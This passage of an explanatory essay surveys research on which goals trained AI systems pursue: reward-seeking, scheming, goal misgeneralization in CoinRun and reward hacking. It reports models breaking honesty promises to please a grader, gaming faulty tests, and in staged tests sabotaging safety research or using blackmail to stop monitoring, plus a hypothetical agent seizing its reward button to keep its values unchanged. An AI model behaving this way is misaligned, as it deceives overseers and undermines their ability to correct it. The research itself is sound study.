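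These results come from a simplified model, and nobody has measured its main quantities, such as how accurately people restore helpful systems. But they show that an AI system's dependence on people is not enough to make selection favour helping them. Lo and Zhao also find that when people judge behaviour imperfectly, weak penalties for self-directed behaviour fail to discourage it, and very strong ones favour systems that merely appear aligned or evade control. If penalties establish real alignment and people later lift them, the alignment gradually erodes unless people continue to favour the systems that help them.

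## Inferring what a model pursues from what it was trained on

Human evolution is indirect evidence about AI systems, so people look instead at what developers train a model to do, and they draw very different conclusions. Some expect a model trained with rewards to pursue reward, and some expect a model trained to predict text to only predict text. Others think that so many goals fit the training data that a model will probably end up with one its developers did not intend.

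### Trained on reward, so it wants reward?

In reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the network's weights. The network need not receive that number, represent it or seek it. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents usually don't try to maximize their reward, although textbooks often describe reinforcement-learning agents as doing so.

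In the simplest policy gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, each weight changes by

step size × reward × slope of the log probability of the chosen action.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 each time it puts trash away. Each reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action. If that computation was "trash ahead, so pick it up", the robot becomes more likely to pick up trash, and reward plays no part in its reasoning.

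Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A toy model can show when training would produce one. Let the log odds that the robot takes an action be u + v, where u counts only if the action completes the task and v counts only if the network predicts that the action will bring reward. Both start at zero. In training, the action that completes the task always brings reward, so each update raises u and v equally. Training stops when the log odds of that action reach 4.4, a probability of about 99%.

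| Network predicts reward? | Tasks in training | u | v | Chance of acting: task done, no reward | Chance of acting: reward, task not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 4.4 | 0 | 99% | 50% |
| Yes | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 90% | 90% |
| Yes | 10 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 60% | 98% |

With ten tasks, each task has its own u but they all share one v, so v rises ten times as much as any u. Only that last robot clearly prefers reward to the task, although all three robots had the same reward rule and behaved identically in training. Turner himself mentions the effect of a broad set of tasks. A comment on *physics of rl toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* likewise suggests that training in diverse environments might favour patterns that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking, if what the network learns in one environment carries over to others.

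Turner expected most agents to be closer to the robot in the first row. A robot learns to deal with trash long before it learns about reward, so training strengthens its trash-related computations first. If it later discovers a button that delivers reward, it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead of trash, which gives it a reason not to. Quintin Pope added that such a robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values.

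Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent explores enough to learn how much reward each option gives. Turner points out that real agents do not explore that much. For example, people can avoid drug addiction by never trying the drug.

In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the argument to policy gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment to plan. A system built to predict each plan's reward and pick the plan with the highest prediction seeks predicted reward because its designers programmed it to. Turner also had not analysed language models, which are trained on text about reward and AI training before reinforcement learning begins. In the toy model, such a network can predict reward from the start, which rules out the first row.

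In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will usually score higher than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will tend to select for reward-seeking over time. Steven Byrnes, who also commented, thought the outcome depends on early training. If reward and task completion coincide in the first examples, the agent may come to want either or both, and an agent that wants to complete the task may avoid experiences that would change that goal.

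Lukas Finnveden answered that reward rarely matches the task that closely. If people rate a model's answers, the model can almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes replied that other influences on training, such as regularization, could outweigh small differences in reward. Finnveden's point is stronger when grading errors are frequent, because in the toy model every reward for an action that does not complete the task raises v and leaves u unchanged.

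### Measuring whether models seek reward

A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They avoided stating the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might recognize the test and act on what it thinks the testers want.

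Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They gave the models a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing |
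|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader against the leadership in both conditions. Both copies of the early version broke the promise less often after reading the documents, which may have made honesty more prominent in general, so the difference between two copies is more informative than either percentage alone. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

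These results are evidence against Turner's expectation that reward would not become a primary motive, at least for language models. They still do not let us infer that a model wants reward because it was trained on reward, since one training run produced both versions of o3 and the early one depended much less on the grader. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader only as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also support several related motives.

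### Trained to predict text, so it only predicts text?

Developers pretrain language models to predict the next token. This describes the loss, not the computation that achieves a low loss, so it does not justify the conclusion some people draw, that these models only predict text and therefore do not reason or plan.

The loss depends only on the probabilities that the network produces, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss however they calculate them. Suppose the training text contains sums such as "37 + 48 = 85", with both numbers between 10 and 99 and each answer a single token. There are 8,100 such sums, and the text contains half of them. One program stores the 4,050 answers it has seen, and another adds the numbers. Both predict the correct answer token with certainty for every sum in the training text, so both have zero loss there. On a new sum, the program that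 adds still has zero loss. The other program has no stored answer, and if it spreads its probability evenly over the 179 possible totals, its loss is −log(1/179), or about 5.2.

A low loss is equally weak evidence that a model does reason or plan. The models in Ma and Rui's experiments found their rhymes in different ways, although they all had the same kind of pretraining objective. Researchers have to study the network or test it on new cases to find out which computation it uses.

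The phrase "only predicts text" also wrongly suggests that a model's outputs cannot do anything. If a program runs the model's text as computer commands, a prediction of what a programmer would type next can delete a file.

The same premise sometimes leads people to the opposite mistake of thinking that a language model wants to predict well. A system that wanted a low prediction error could steer conversations towards repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Pretraining neither rewards nor discourages such steering, because the text is fixed before the model sees it, so the loss alone is no reason to expect it. In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia holds that the simplest function that predicts web text is probably just a predictor. That is reasonable as a claim about aims, but it does not limit what the predictor can calculate, and it does not cover the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning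 that usually follow.

Even "prediction" can be ambiguous. Suppose an engineer labels statements as true or false and every label in the training data is correct. As *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains, a model could learn to give the correct label or the label the engineer would give. Both policies are optimal on the training data, but they differ on any statement that would fool the engineer. The paper proves more generally that training in an environment that does not distinguish two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. How likely this is depends on something the result does not specify, and counting arguments are an attempt to supply it.

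### Counting the goals that fit

*Counting arguments in ai safety* describes a counting argument as the inference that, because a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report discusses "scheming", in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. One argument for expecting scheming is that almost any ambitious long-term goal could give a system a reason to do it, whereas a system that behaves well for other reasons needs a more particular kind of goal, so there are many more possible schemers. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of this argument. Because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer that scores well, he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

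Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never work on new data. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,024 possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a network has learned the labels of 512 of them. There are 2⁵¹² ways to label the rest, and only about one in 10⁸³ of these is at least 90% correct. If training picked a labelling at random from those that fit the data, the network would almost certainly do no better than guessing on new inputs. Real networks often do very well on new inputs, so training does not pick at random.

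One response to Belrose and Pope is that researchers avoid overfitting because they spent decades developing ways to prevent it, and nobody has comparable methods for scheming. The experiments on random labels weaken this response, since networks without the usual regularizers still did well on new photographs. But the experiments also show that how well a network does on new examples depends on the data as well as the algorithm, so Belrose and Pope cannot assume that results about photographs also apply to goals.

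In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares these arguments to one made by creationists, who count the possible forms of something such as a protein, note that almost none work, and conclude that nature could not have found a working one at random. Suppose only one chain of 20 amino acids works, and each position could hold any of 20 kinds, so that there are about 10²⁶ possible chains. If selection can keep each correct position as soon as it appears, finding the working chain takes only about 400 tries on average.

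The comparison shows why a count of possibilities is not a probability, but it is a weaker objection to Carlsmith's argument. Selection finds the working protein because partly correct chains do better than wrong ones. A schemer and a well-intentioned model could get the same score in training, in which case selection by score would not favor either one.

What matters, then, is how training chooses among solutions that score equally well. The odds of an unintended goal are

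(unintended goals ÷ intended goals) × (average chance of reaching each unintended goal ÷ average chance of reaching each intended goal).

Suppose 1,000 unintended goals and one intended goal fit the data. If training is 1,000 times as likely to reach the intended goal as any particular unintended one, it is as likely to reach the intended goal as to reach any of the others combined. A counting argument gives only the ratio of unintended to intended goals, which depends on how finely one divides up goals. In the earlier two-weight example, infinitely many solutions had zero loss, but gradient descent from (0, 0) always reached (1, 1).

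Belrose and Pope are right that a count alone doesn't give a probability. But this does not make the intended goal likely, since an algorithm that always reaches the same solution may always reach the wrong one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that rival predictions, including reward-seeking and almost arbitrary long-term goals, are justified in the same way, by arguing that the motive would lead to behaviour that scores well in training. Choosing between them therefore requires evidence about which motives training tends to produce.

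### The coin at the end of the level

Some of the first such evidence came from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents only for reaching the coin and always placed it at the right end of the level during training. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, consistently across repeated training runs.

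In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers or users give a system is a poor proxy for what they want. CoinRun is a case of misgeneralization rather than misspecification because the reward was correct.

Langosco and colleagues needed to distinguish agents that pursue the wrong goal in a new environment from agents that fail because they are lost. They defined goal misgeneralization as low reward in the new environment combined with behaviour that is more probable for an agent pursuing some goal than for a device following a fixed rule. In a simple grid, one agent went to the goal's old position. Its behaviour had a −log probability of 14.1 for a goal-seeker and 30 for a device, where lower values mean more probable.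 Another agent had memorized a route and got stuck. Its values were 72 and 69, so it counted as a device. The calculation is impractical in large environments, so there they relied on watching what the agents did.

An agent that runs right will get some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin.

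The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable, and the agent kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the agent's "critic", which learns to estimate future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Two parts of one system, trained on the same reward, had therefore learned to track different things, neither of which was the coin.

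Adding a little variety to the training often fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, however, agents kept heading for the usual corner unless the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training. Developers can add such variety only if they have thought of a wrong goal the model might learn and can build cases that separate it from the right one.

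Language models can make the same kind of error. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on correctly labelled questions whose answer was always option A. The model learned to choose by position, and its behaviour also changed on data it had never trained on.

### Predicting the wrong goal

If training has consistent biases, researchers may be able to predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it favoured colour over shape.

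Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices in 108 agents. They trained 12 agents to reach one coloured shape, such as a red cross, and then trained 96 copies of these agents on a second goal. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 attempts per pair.

Training had not determined what the agents should do when there were two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability

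1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the agent should choose each over the next 73% of the time, and the first over the third 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow-gem result, so the direction of the bias depends on the network or the environment. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Predicting what an agent would pursue therefore required more than its latest objective, but a simple model that included its whole training history predicted its preferences well. These are small networks in simple mazes, and it is not known whether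 large language models follow such a regular pattern.

### Reward hacking and wider misbehaviour

In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models that learned to do this in coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable largely prevented this wider misbehaviour, although the models still hacked. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

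In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code, and the instructions hinted at both. They then measured misbehaviour in conversations with an automated auditor and in two staged situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system to monitor it, and in the other, it could frame a colleague for breaking the law.

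Models that learned to hack without the inoculating instruction became more misaligned in these tests, while models trained with it scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. The problems and the reward were the same in both cases, so the reward alone did not determine what else the models learned. One explanation is that hacking against the developers' wishes strengthens a general tendency to behave badly, while hacking with permission does not.

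The benefit of inoculation may not be general. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of tasks, with five training runs for each instruction. They also report that a team at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

They also tried to give the model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models not trained on them, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs.

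Other documents did have the intended effect. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that the morality of an act depends on its results. The original model did not associate the two, and learning to hack made it more consequentialist only if it had first been trained on these documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could create a new association but could not override an existing one between hacking and bad behaviour. If so, predicting what a reward will teach a model requires knowing what the model already associates with the rewarded behaviour, and asking the model for its opinion may not reveal this.

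The reward still matters. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained models to follow written principles, including a rule against gaming evaluations, and found that the models still learned to reward hack when they were then rewarded for breaking that rule.
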